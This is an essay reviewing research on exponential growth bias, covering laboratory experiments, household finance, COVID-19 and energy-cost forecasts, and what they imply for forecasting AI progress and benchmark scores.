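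The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers argued in 2013 that people damp trends because they expect them to behave like those in everyday life, where growth often slows. They rejected the simplest explanation, that people start from the last point and adjust too little, because their subjects forecast more change than the series implied when a trend was shallow or already slowing. Expecting growth to slow can be reasonable, since many real trends turn out to be logistic.

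Forecasters who damp a growth trend can be right on average and still be wrong in every experiment where the growth continues. Suppose a quantity has been doubling each period and is equally likely to double six more times or to stop growing now. It will either reach 64 times its present value or stay where it is. A forecaster who wants to minimize the average squared error, measured in doublings, should predict three doublings, or 8 times the present value. If every series in a laboratory experiment keeps growing, that forecast will always be three doublings too low, and the experimenter will record a bias.

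This defence does not apply to every low answer. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that nothing would stop the growth, although students with 20 seconds to answer may have relied on habit anyway. The type of chart people see also affects their forecasts, even though it gives them no reason to expect slower growth. ScienceAlert reported on a British study in which more than 4,000 people predicted a fictitious company's sales, and their forecasts were consistently lower when they saw past sales as a bar chart.

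### Experts, calculators and time

Evidence that expertise protects people from the bias is mixed. Keren asked people in Canada and people in Israel, who had lived through far higher inflation, to estimate future prices from a given inflation rate. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis' errors were significantly smaller, and the result held in a further experiment after Israel changed its currency unit. Wagenaar and Sagaria, however, had found that daily experience with growth processes did not improve people's extrapolations. In a 2009 paper on economic growth, Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer reported that experts, like laypeople, misperceive its effects.

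General education offers little protection against the bias. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between education and accuracy, and Schonger and Sele found a strong bias in a highly educated sample that showed awareness of it. Specific knowledge may help more, since people who knew more mathematics underestimated noisy exponential graphs less. Results on financial literacy conflict. Königsheim and colleagues found no significant link between financial literacy and the bias, but they cite a study by Johan Almenberg and Christer Gerdes in which people with higher financial literacy were less biased.

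None of these groups is much like professional forecasters, who can fit a growth rate to data and use software to compound it. Levy and Tasoff allowed their subjects to use any tool, but only 6% reported using an online calculator. Those who did had a median *α* of 0.96, compared with 0.56 for the rest, though more accurate people may also have been more likely to use one. In Königsheim and colleagues' experiment, everyone had a scientific calculator, but using it did not reduce the bias. They point out that people must first recognise that a calculation is needed.

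An analyst who projects computing power for a living has to decide which growth rate to use and how long it will last, whereas the experimenters chose both for their subjects. Low answers in the laboratory therefore cannot show whether a professional who uses a lower growth rate is making a mistake. They may be more relevant to experts who answer a long survey quickly and without a spreadsheet, because those experts work in conditions closer to those of Wagenaar's students.

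## Experiments on correcting the bias by framing and training

In March 2020 Schonger and Sele asked Swiss university students about an imaginary country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. At 9% daily growth, the country would have about 13,000 cases after 30 days. Students who saw the growth rate gave a median answer of 5,000, and 65% of them guessed too low. Students who saw the equivalent doubling time, eight days, gave a median answer of 15,000, and 41% guessed too low.

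The slight overshoot may come from rounding. Thirty days contain 3.75 eight-day periods, and rounding up to four doublings turns 1,000 into 16,000. When cases doubled every three days, the median answer was 256,000, which is 1,000 doubled eight times instead of the correct ten. Perhaps many students counted doublings and stopped early or lost track, since Schonger and Sele had asked them not to use calculators.

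### Asking for a date instead of a quantity

Other students in the same experiment estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases (Schonger and Sele, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). All 459 students also estimated the benefit of measures that would slow growth from 26% to 9% a day, either as cases avoided in 30 days or as days gained before the millionth case. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit.

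| Question | Correct answer | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1,000,000 | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Days to a million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days to a million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
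| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Asking for a date changed the error itself as well as its units. A student who expects 15,000 cases after 30 days, and growth to continue at that pace, should expect the millionth case after about 76 days. The median student asked for the date said 30 days. The date is also easy to calculate from a doubling time, because going from 974 cases to a million takes about ten doublings, or 80 days at eight days each.

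Experts who predict dates for AI milestones may not do as well, because they usually have to supply the growth rate and the target level themselves.

Students found it even harder to judge a change in the growth rate than to judge growth itself. Most of those who were asked about avoided cases first gave a number smaller than the difference between their own forecasts for fast and slow growth. A similar error in AI forecasting would be to think that a modest slowdown in a trend hardly affects the level it eventually reaches.

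Recasting growth as decline may also help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports experiments in which people did much better with falling series than with rising ones. But those subjects had to work out the rate of change themselves, so the benefit may not extend to people who already know the rate.

### Knowing about the bias

After the forecasting questions, Schonger and Sele showed the students the fast-growth question again and asked how most other participants had answered it. Among students who had forecast case numbers, 83% of those given the growth rate and 91% of those given the doubling time said that most answers were too low or far too low. Most of these students had themselves guessed too low, even though they evidently knew of the bias.

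About two thirds of the students who had forecast dates thought that most participants had named too late a date, although the median answer was exactly right. Someone who has heard of exponential growth bias may therefore see it in other people's forecasts even when it is mostly absent.

### Warnings and intermediate steps

Warning people about the bias can help if the warning includes a usable number. In the experiments for *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast recruited Americans online in the second half of March 2020. Some participants read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine cases rising "at a steady and constant pace", when the number actually "doubles and keeps doubling every three days". They then guessed the number of cases on each of the preceding days. Their guesses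 curved upwards more than the control group's, though the warning removed only part of the bias. They also supported social distancing more strongly.

The control group did not see the doubling time, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the warning. Schonger and Sele's results suggest that the doubling time mattered more.

In another experiment, all participants saw the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half of them first had to write down estimates for four intermediate dates, each three days apart. Their final estimates were on average 173% higher than the control group's. They also supported social distancing and a lockdown more strongly, and a statistical analysis linked this to their higher estimates.

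In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated this test with 124 German students in November 2020. They expected a smaller bias, because most of the students had recently studied mathematics at school and had heard about exponential growth in the news for months. All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 three days later, and had to estimate the total on 9 April. Five more doublings would give 1.6 million. The control group had to notice the doubling for themselves. The others read that the easiest method was to double the number every three days, and had space to write down the intermediate values. Their mean estimate was 142% higher than the control group's.

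Careless answers may have inflated these averages. Jäckle and Ettensperger re-examined the American data and found many implausibly high estimates, even at the earliest intermediate dates. They suspected that 10–15% of participants had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Such errors do not cancel out, because a guess can be too high by any amount but cannot fall below zero. A few careless answers can therefore raise the average without anyone understanding growth better. The medians that Schonger and Sele reported are much less sensitive to this problem.

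In both studies, the question itself included the intermediate steps. Neither study tested whether people would later break a new problem into steps without a prompt, so the gain may have been limited to questions that supplied them. This limitation doesn't matter for forecasters who already work in steps.

### Linear and logarithmic graphs

People extend straight lines well, so plotting exponential growth on a logarithmic scale should reduce the bias. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they underestimated growth less on a logarithmic scale, and also when the points followed a curve without noise.

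Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found a more limited benefit from logarithmic graphs. They explained logarithmic scales to 122 volunteers, showed them the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics, and asked for the number of cases on day 30. With average growth of 31% a day, estimates from logarithmic graphs were close to correct, and at 34% they were still better than estimates from linear graphs. At 36% and above, the logarithmic graphs had a clear advantage only over linear graphs whose axis ran to 10,000, which made the early growth look almost flat. Changing the range of the axis did not affect estimates from logarithmic graphs, which makes them useful when one chart has to show both an early trend and an advanced one.

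Other readers did worse with a logarithmic scale. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, showed about 2,000 US residents a graph of American Covid deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked them to predict the total a week later. They counted a prediction as reasonable if it fell inside a statistical model's 95% range. About 41% of the linear group's predictions did, compared with 30% of the logarithmic group's. The logarithmic group predicted more deaths, and its average prediction was unreasonably high. About 41% of that group correctly said in which of two periods deaths had risen more, compared with 84% of the linear group.

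Some of this conflict arises because reading a value off a graph is a different task from extending the graph. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) showed 95 students in Vilnius imaginary case numbers for three countries, on either a linear or a logarithmic graph. On the logarithmic graph, one point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, at about 316. Only 42% of the students with that graph chose the nearest option, 300, and many chose 500, as if the axis were linear. But when asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% of the logarithmic group answered correctly, compared with 60% of the linear group.

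The students also had to predict a number, and the correct answer was 640. With the linear graph, language students answered 282 on average and computer science students 414. The logarithmic group's average was about 750 higher than the linear group's, or roughly 1,100. The linear group's average was therefore a little over half the correct value, and the logarithmic group's was about 1.7 times it. Misreading the axis could account for part of the logarithmic group's overshoot. A student who extended the line perfectly but read the axis as if it were linear would answer about 825 instead of 640.

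Participants in the experiment by Ciccione and colleagues made similar overestimates when a logarithmic graph showed a smooth curve instead of noisy data. A 2018 study found that even professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately with linear axes than with logarithmic ones.

Changing the scale also has uncertain effects on people's opinions. In the study by Romano and colleagues, readers of the linear graph were more worried about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but were less supportive of closing them in the first place. These differences appeared only after statistical adjustment for factors that included how well people had understood the graphs. A Canadian study, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found no effect on support for confinement.

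### Teaching people to compound

The Vilnius students then saw two slides that explained how to read their graph, with extra labels and gridlines, and answered the same questions again. Predictions from the linear graph improved to an average of 406 among language students and 615 among computer science students. The lesson on logarithmic scales raised the share who read the halfway point correctly from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. These gains are weak evidence of lasting learning, because the retest was immediate, used the same data and kept the clearer graphs. The researchers also could not tell whether the slides had taught the students something or just made them look more carefully.

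Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, gave 354 American adults a five-to-ten-minute tutorial. Before the tutorial, he asked them what $30,000 in savings would become after 30 years at 10%, and what a $30,000 car would cost after 30 years of 10% inflation. Both answers are $523,482. Without a calculator, the median estimates were $125,000 for the savings and $120,000 for the car, about what simple interest gives. With a calculator, the medians rose to $300,000 and $150,000, and fewer than 40% of people got either answer right. Some people evidently needed to learn how to set up the calculation, and perhaps to notice that rising prices compound as savings do.

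Half the participants then learned to use an interactive spreadsheet, and the rest learned the formula. Both tutorials greatly reduced the bias, with and without a calculator, and neither worked significantly better than the other. The benefit was greatest for people who had not known how to do the calculation. However, Foltice retested everyone in the same session, using the same two rates and 30-year period. Every participant also received a tutorial, so some of the improvement could have come from repetition.

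*In Equations We Trust?* (Foltice and Langer, 2016) found that people who could calculate compound savings also made better estimates without a calculator, for both savings and debts. This suggests that knowing the formula helps with other problems and that these people had some intuitive grasp of compounding, though they may also differ from others in other ways. Some relied on the formula too much, applying a version of it to loans and producing balances well above the amount originally borrowed.

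Teaching people about exponential growth does not always correct the bias. Schonger and Sele cite Levy and Tasoff's study, and a later one by Foltice and Langer with American students, as cases where teaching had almost no effect. Levy and Tasoff had tried a simple graph, according to *Is my visualization better than yours?*. People who learn to handle growth may still misjudge shrinking quantities. Cordes and colleagues cite a 1991 finding by MacKinnon and Wearing that people's accuracy differs systematically between exponential growth and decline towards a limit.

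Schonger and Sele recommend teaching students to choose among curve types, such as linear, logarithmic and logistic, before calculating. They also want to correct the idea that exponential growth is always fast, a belief that can lead people to miss it while the numbers are still small. This advice seems better suited to forecasting than a rule to expect more growth, but they did not test it as a course.

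### Feedback and forecasting practice

Most of these lessons are too brief to show how experience would affect the bias. The best evidence for a lasting effect concerns a different error. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, Niu and Harvey (2022) told people the actual inflation rate after each forecast. People's forecasts had been too high and too confident, and the feedback reduced both errors. The improvement continued after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something and were not just trying harder while being checked. But they were correcting overestimates of a rate, so the result may not apply to people who underestimate how much something will grow at a known rate. AI forecasters can get similar feedback by checking old forecasts against results, though it arrives slowly and rarely shows which mistake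 they made.

Forecasting tournaments have tested training over longer periods. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes online lessons that taught volunteers, among other things, to extend trends over time, average several predictions and avoid overconfidence. Trained forecasters were 6–11% more accurate than untrained ones in each tournament year. It is not known how much of that improvement came from the advice on trends, which did not specifically address exponential growth. Field trials involving real savings decisions test more directly whether lessons about compounding change behaviour.

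### The tools AI forecasters already use

People who analyse AI trends for a living already use most of these corrections. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how organisations such as Epoch AI and METR track and extrapolate several trends, including computing power and benchmark scores, and can check one against another. Analysts often express growth rates as doubling times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on time horizons, cites an early estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Analysts who use logarithmic charts, doubling times and spreadsheets are unlikely to underestimate a trend just by failing to compound it.

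Doubling times can also make progress look faster than it is. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how well AI performs workplace tasks, plots the length of task that models can complete on a logarithmic axis and gives doubling times for it, but warns that the doubling times depend on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that, near a 50% success rate, doubling a task's length lowers a model's success rate by 10 percentage points. Raising the success rate by five points at every length then extends the 50% time horizon by about 40%. If doubling the length lowers the success rate by only 2.5 points, the same improvement quadruples the horizon. The researchers therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

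No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how the way an AI trend is displayed affects forecasts of it. The closest evidence comes from experiments on imaginary epidemics and savings accounts, where the growth rate is known or the curve is simple. It would be fairly easy to show AI researchers the same data on linear and logarithmic axes, ask for forecasts a year ahead and compare them with the outcome. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether the charts common in AI forecasting make experts' forecasts more accurate or lead them to overshoot, as Romano's readers did.

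Even accurate compounding can produce an overestimate if growth slows. Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to forecast the next 15 days of the epidemic and counted higher estimates as an improvement, because cases had been doubling every three days. At that rate, a total grows fivefold in a week. In the week to 25 April, American deaths rose 39%, from 39,014 to 54,256, according to figures in the study by Romano and colleagues. A participant who had learned to keep doubling and was still doing so in late April would have made forecasts that were much too high.

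## Evidence from household finance, epidemics and energy forecasts

People seldom record forecasts that researchers can check outside the laboratory, so economists have looked for signs of exponential growth bias in household debts and assets. Stango and Zinman used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people the total they would expect to repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that total implied. People who made larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less, held a smaller share of their portfolios in stocks and had a lower net worth. They also used financial advice more and gained more from it.

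The survey question is a poor measure of how people handle compounding. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and expects to repay $1,200 in monthly installments over a year. The interest is $200, so 20% seems the natural answer. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays off part of the debt every month and on average owes only a little more than half of the $1,000. Someone who allowed for the shrinking debt but ignored compounding would answer 37%, so most of the error in answering 20% comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks. Levy and Tasoff add that the survey included only one such question, offered no payment for accuracy, and may have reflected people's beliefs about typical loan rates.

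Levy and Tasoff had a better measure, the *α* they estimated from ten paid questions, and could match it to financial records for 296 people. After adjusting for income, age, education and household size, they found that a person who compounds correctly has 55–90% more in assets than one who ignores compounding. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range of roughly 9% to 120% around the lower figure. They also warn that the link may not be causal, and mention that it could run the other way. People with savings might learn about compounding by watching their money grow.

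In theory, the bias could push saving in either direction. Someone who underestimates the return on savings sees less reason to save, but also thinks they need to put aside more to reach a given target. The bias also makes future wages seem more valuable today. At 5% interest, $100 due in 30 years is worth $23 now, but a person who uses simple interest would value it at $40, and might feel rich enough to spend more. In Levy and Tasoff's model, people with the bias overspend early in life if they are willing enough to shift spending from one year to another in response to changes in returns.

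Levy and Tasoff also cite later work by Stango and Zinman on a change in American lending rules. The gap between the interest rates paid by the most and least biased borrowers narrowed when the law required lenders to disclose annual rates and regulators enforced the requirement. This suggests that lenders had been charging biased borrowers more, which a correlation between bias and debt could not show.

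### A randomised test with pension savers

The strongest evidence about real savings comes from an experiment in rural China. In *Financial illiteracy and pension contributions*, Song (2020) tested whether a short lesson on compound interest changed how much people paid into a government pension. Farmers could contribute between 100 and 500 yuan a year, and the government added a subsidy. In 2011 interviewers visited 1,330 households and surveyed 1,104 of them, assigning households to three groups in rotation along each village road. All three groups heard how the pension worked. One group also saw the benefits they could expect at each contribution level, and another saw the same figures after a lesson on compound interest. Song then collected the official records of what they paid.

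| What the household received | Average contribution (yuan) | Correct on a new compounding question |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the pension | 133 | 3.5% |
| Explanation and benefit figures | 156 | 6.3% |
| Explanation, benefit figures and lesson | 182 | 7.0% |

After adjusting for differences between households, Song estimated that the lesson and figures together raised contributions by about 40%, and the figures alone by 15–19%. Most households still chose the minimum contribution.

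Song argues that the lesson worked by improving people's understanding of compound interest. The benefit figures assumed that a person started contributing at 30. Households around that age responded about equally with or without the lesson, but the lesson made a larger difference for people in their forties, perhaps because it helped them adapt the figures to their own case. The lesson also had more effect on people who had underestimated compound interest than on those who had overestimated it. But only about 14 households had overestimated it, since more than half of those who took the lesson could not answer the question.

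The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with Song's explanation. Very few people could solve a new compounding problem afterwards, and those who had taken the lesson did barely better than those who had only seen the benefit figures. Compounding also makes little difference at the pension's interest rate of 2.5%. Over 30 years, 100 yuan grows to about 210, compared with 175 under simple interest. One example in the lesson used 9%, at which 100 yuan grows to 1,327. Some households may have contributed more because the lesson made saving sound attractive, rather than because they had learned to calculate its value.

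### Covid-19 predictions and behaviour

*Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures* (2020) gave online participants from around the world several weeks of real case numbers from the COVID-19 pandemic and asked them to predict later ones. Their predictions curved upwards much less than the actual numbers did. Participants with the bias also reported following the World Health Organization's safety advice less closely, and breaches of the rules alarmed them less. This is only a correlation, since a person who was not worried about the virus might have both predicted fewer cases and taken fewer precautions. In the experiment, showing the data as numbers instead of a graph reduced the bias, but this does not establish whether compliance would have improved.

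*Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2020) comes closer to testing cause and effect. People who underestimated the spread were more optimistic about the economy and invested more in a risky asset. The researchers then randomly gave some participants feedback on their errors or a statistical model's forecast range. Both reduced the bias more than asking people to predict in short steps did. The corrections also reduced risky investment and economic optimism, though participants may have been reacting to a worrying number rather than understanding compounding better.

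Teichman and Zamir extend the argument to governments and blame the bias for many countries' slow response to the pandemic. But governments had other reasons to hesitate, including the cost of closing an economy, and they could ask epidemiologists for projections. Whether the bias affected policy depends partly on whether the experts had it too. In *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, healthcare workers underestimated the pandemic's scale and duration, though by less than other people.

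### Expert forecasts of the pandemic

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared forecasts from 140 British experts with those from 2,086 members of the public. The experts were recruited through social media. They were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and included 19 epidemiologists. Nearly all of them answered between 7 and 12 April 2020. The table gives the median forecasts for the end of the year. "Numerate public" means those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

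| Question | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 |

The experts' median forecast for deaths was 1.3 doublings too low, and the public's median forecast for infections was almost five doublings too low. Everyone also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the outcome. Those ranges contained the outcome for 36–57% of experts and 8–20% of the public, depending on the question. The four results are not independent, because Recchia and colleagues estimated infections by dividing deaths by the fatality rate.

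Neglect of compounding could explain the low forecasts of deaths and infections, but other explanations fit as well. Britain had been in lockdown for two weeks, so the year-end total depended on how long restrictions lasted and whether a second wave followed, and could not be found by compounding the current growth rate for nine months. Many members of the public may also have counted only confirmed cases when forecasting infections. Their medians of 250,000 infections and 20,000 deaths imply 80 deaths per 1,000 infections, a fatality rate even higher than the one they gave when asked directly. Part of the experts' advantage came from knowing more about the fatality rate, which doesn't involve growth.

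American experts forecast the COVID-19 epidemic while it was still growing very fast. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 41 specialists in infectious-disease modelling in 13 weekly rounds from February to May 2020, with 15 to 22 taking part each time. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities into a combined forecast. In the first four rounds, its median for reported cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. Over the next nine rounds, the median was on average 2.5% too high. Its 90% range contained the outcome every time.

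From 9 March, the experts received feedback on their earlier forecasts, and McAndrew and Reich note that accuracy improved afterwards. The average error was small, but some individual errors were large. In the survey of 16–17 March, the upper end of the combined forecast's 80% range for 22 March was about 24,000 cases, but the count reached 33,404. For 29 March the upper end was 81,500, and the count reached 139,061. Recchia and colleagues infer that the 29 March count exceeded the highest estimate of 15 of the 18 experts. Forecasts in the later rounds were still slightly too high on average, so some of the others must have been overestimates. Growth also slowed in April, which made week-ahead forecasts easier with or without feedback.

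People who neglect compounding should forecast the next period well and do worse further ahead, but these experts did nearly the opposite. Their early forecasts of cases were about one doubling too low within a week. Yet on 16 March, when the United States had fewer than 100 Covid deaths, they gave a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths by the end of the year, which required over 11 doublings. Across five surveys, their median forecasts for the year's deaths ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The actual total was about 337,000, so the medians were 0.4 to 1.2 doublings too low, even though they were made eight to ten months ahead.

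The comparison is an imperfect test, because an expert can estimate the year's deaths from the fatality rate and the share of people likely to catch the virus, without projecting growth. Still, someone who ignored compounding would be unlikely to have considered 250,000 deaths so likely. The early errors on cases may have had more to do with testing than with ignoring compounding. Laboratories were rapidly expanding their testing capacity, so reported cases could grow faster than infections, and an expert who judged the spread of the virus correctly could still forecast too few reported cases.

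Practised forecasters did not do better on this question. In early May, the median estimate among users of the forecasting platform Metaculus was 197,000 deaths for the year, compared with the experts' 256,000. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reports that groups of people outperformed mathematical models at short-range forecasts of Covid cases in Germany, Poland and Britain, but not at forecasts of deaths.

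Experts had instead overestimated the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 37% of published predictions were within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Even among the seven "best case" predictions, four were too high. If epidemiologists tended to neglect compounding, their forecasts should have been too low for Ebola as well. It seems more likely that they misjudged how soon each epidemic would slow.

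### Forecasts of energy costs

Energy forecasts cover years instead of weeks. Many are about falling prices, where neglecting compounding makes forecasts too low and damping the trend makes them too high.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies. Some came from expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists give a range of possible values and their probabilities. The others came from four statistical models that extend past trends. Such models assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage either each year (a general form of Moore's law) or each time cumulative production doubles (a version of Wright's law). Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on the histories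 of 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

The models did better than the experts. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often, and their medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that both methods mostly underestimated progress, and that the medians were too high for five technologies. Meng and colleagues caution that they studied only a few technologies, whose costs tend to move together, and that no forecast extended more than ten years ahead. A single decade of rapid progress in clean energy could produce much of this result.

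The models compound automatically, so neglect of compounding cannot explain their errors. It does not fit the experts' errors either, because it would have made their cost forecasts too low rather than too high. Meng and colleagues think policy and market forces changed the energy sector and made costs fall faster than before. The experts' errors were larger than the models', which suggests they also expected less progress than the past trend implied.

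Forecasts of wind power costs show how a reasonable trend extrapolation can fail. In 2015 the median specialist expected onshore costs to keep falling at roughly the historical rate of 10–20% for each doubling of capacity. Over the next five years they fell by 35–46% per doubling, to below even the median specialist's low-cost scenario, which was meant to have only a 10% chance of being too high. Specialists making new forecasts in 2020 started from the lower cost but expected about the same percentage decline as the 2015 group. The new forecasts may prove correct if the rapid decline in those five years was exceptional.

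Experts' forecasts were even further off for batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* draws on a database of forecasts in which experts expected battery packs for electric trucks to cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Market prices fell to that level in 2024. The paper recommends extrapolating instead, because costs have fallen 28% with each doubling of cumulative production and production has grown 60% a year. Its extrapolation gives a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

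But extrapolation also needs to allow for trends slowing down. If both battery trends continued unchanged from 2024 to 2050, a kilowatt-hour of battery would cost about 30 cents. The price would fall from $100 to $27 after only four more doublings of production, or about six years at the current growth rate, so a forecast of $27 for 2050 must assume that at least one of these trends will slow greatly. The choice of model also matters. *The structure of technological learning* points out that equally defensible ways of modelling past experience can give very different forecasts for the same technology.

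### Official forecasts of solar power

The best-known series of low forecasts comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. A graph by Auke Hoekstra, discussed in Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, compares the agency's successive projections of annual solar installations with actual installations. Each new projection started from the latest, higher figure and then stayed roughly flat. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the 2018 projection had installations declining to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035. The world installed 593 gigawatts in 2024.

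Constant annual installations make total capacity rise in a straight line, as a person who ignores compounding would predict. Koomey looks for the cause in the assumptions of the agency's detailed energy model. The projections assumed that governments would keep roughly their current policies, so they were not the agency's view of the most likely future. The model seems to have treated policy as the main reason for solar growth. Koomey finds this inconsistent with constant installations, because if policies had produced the past growth, keeping them should have allowed it to continue. Panels also became 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of production, which should have increased demand. He suspects that the model arbitrarily limited how much solar power a grid could take.

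A projected decline in annual installations is stronger evidence that the agency assumed a slowdown. A forecaster who ignored compounding completely would still project constant annual installations, so exponential growth bias alone cannot explain how low the 2018 projection was.

The agency's shorter-range forecasts, which are meant to predict what will happen, also needed large upward revisions. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reported that the agency had raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% in six months. By December 2022, its forecast for renewable growth was 76% higher than two years before (Gabbatiss, 2022, *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*). The agency attributed the latest increase to new government policies. New policies can reasonably explain one revision, but a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests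 that forecasters should have allowed for further policy changes.

The errors were concentrated in the fastest-growing part of the energy system. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022. They wrote in a column for pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its solar projections were far too low. Accuracy about a large, slow-moving total is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a small part that keeps doubling.

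Recent revisions have not all been upward. In October 2025 the agency cut its forecast of renewable growth for 2025–30 by 5%, mainly because it expected less solar, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported. It expected nearly 600 gigawatts of new solar in 2025. Its latest long-range scenarios again keep installations nearly flat, averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. If solar growth is levelling off, the assumption of flat installations will start to give good forecasts after failing for years.

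### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI experts could repeat the solar forecasters' mistake if they raise their starting point after every surprise but keep expecting the same slowdown. One can check for this by comparing the growth rate implied by each new forecast with the rate over the previous few years. A lower forecast rate may be right, but an expert who has repeatedly predicted a slowdown that didn't happen should have a specific reason to expect one now. Asking for that reason would be more useful than teaching the expert how to calculate compound growth.

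Asking experts about what they know best and leaving the projection to a model may also help. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs, and a model converts the ratings into a likely rate of cost reduction. In tests on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%. AI researchers might also be better at judging whether a training method will keep working than at predicting a benchmark score two years ahead, though the energy evidence cannot establish that.

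The comparison with AI forecasting is weaker in other respects. Modellers of solar costs have decades of data in a stable unit, while AI forecasters often have only a few years of scores on a benchmark that will soon reach its ceiling. The American Covid experts also saw their errors within a week, and AI forecasters seldom get feedback that quickly.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. An alarming epidemic forecast may lead people to stay at home, so that fewer are infected than predicted, whereas a forecast of rapid AI progress may attract investment that helps make it come true.

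Finally, people who compare AI with solar power or the early pandemic choose cases in which growth continued and sceptics were wrong. A comparison with the 2014 Ebola forecasts would suggest the opposite lesson. These examples show that experts can be badly wrong about a real exponential trend, but not how often such trends continue or whether AI's will.

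## Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people took part, for prizes of $5,000 per benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The other two measured how well a system recognised what was happening in videos, and how well it classified images that an adversary had subtly altered to fool it.

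At the time, the best scores were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The table compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought a score of even 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt had expected less progress than they did. But the forecasters overestimated progress on altered images.

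Google published a MATH score of 50.3% for its Minerva model on 30 June, the last day that counted for the forecast. The previous record was about 7%. The forecast was therefore a large underestimate, but if Google had published a day later, it would have been nearly twice the actual score. Even then, the forecasters would have misjudged how much the models were about to improve.

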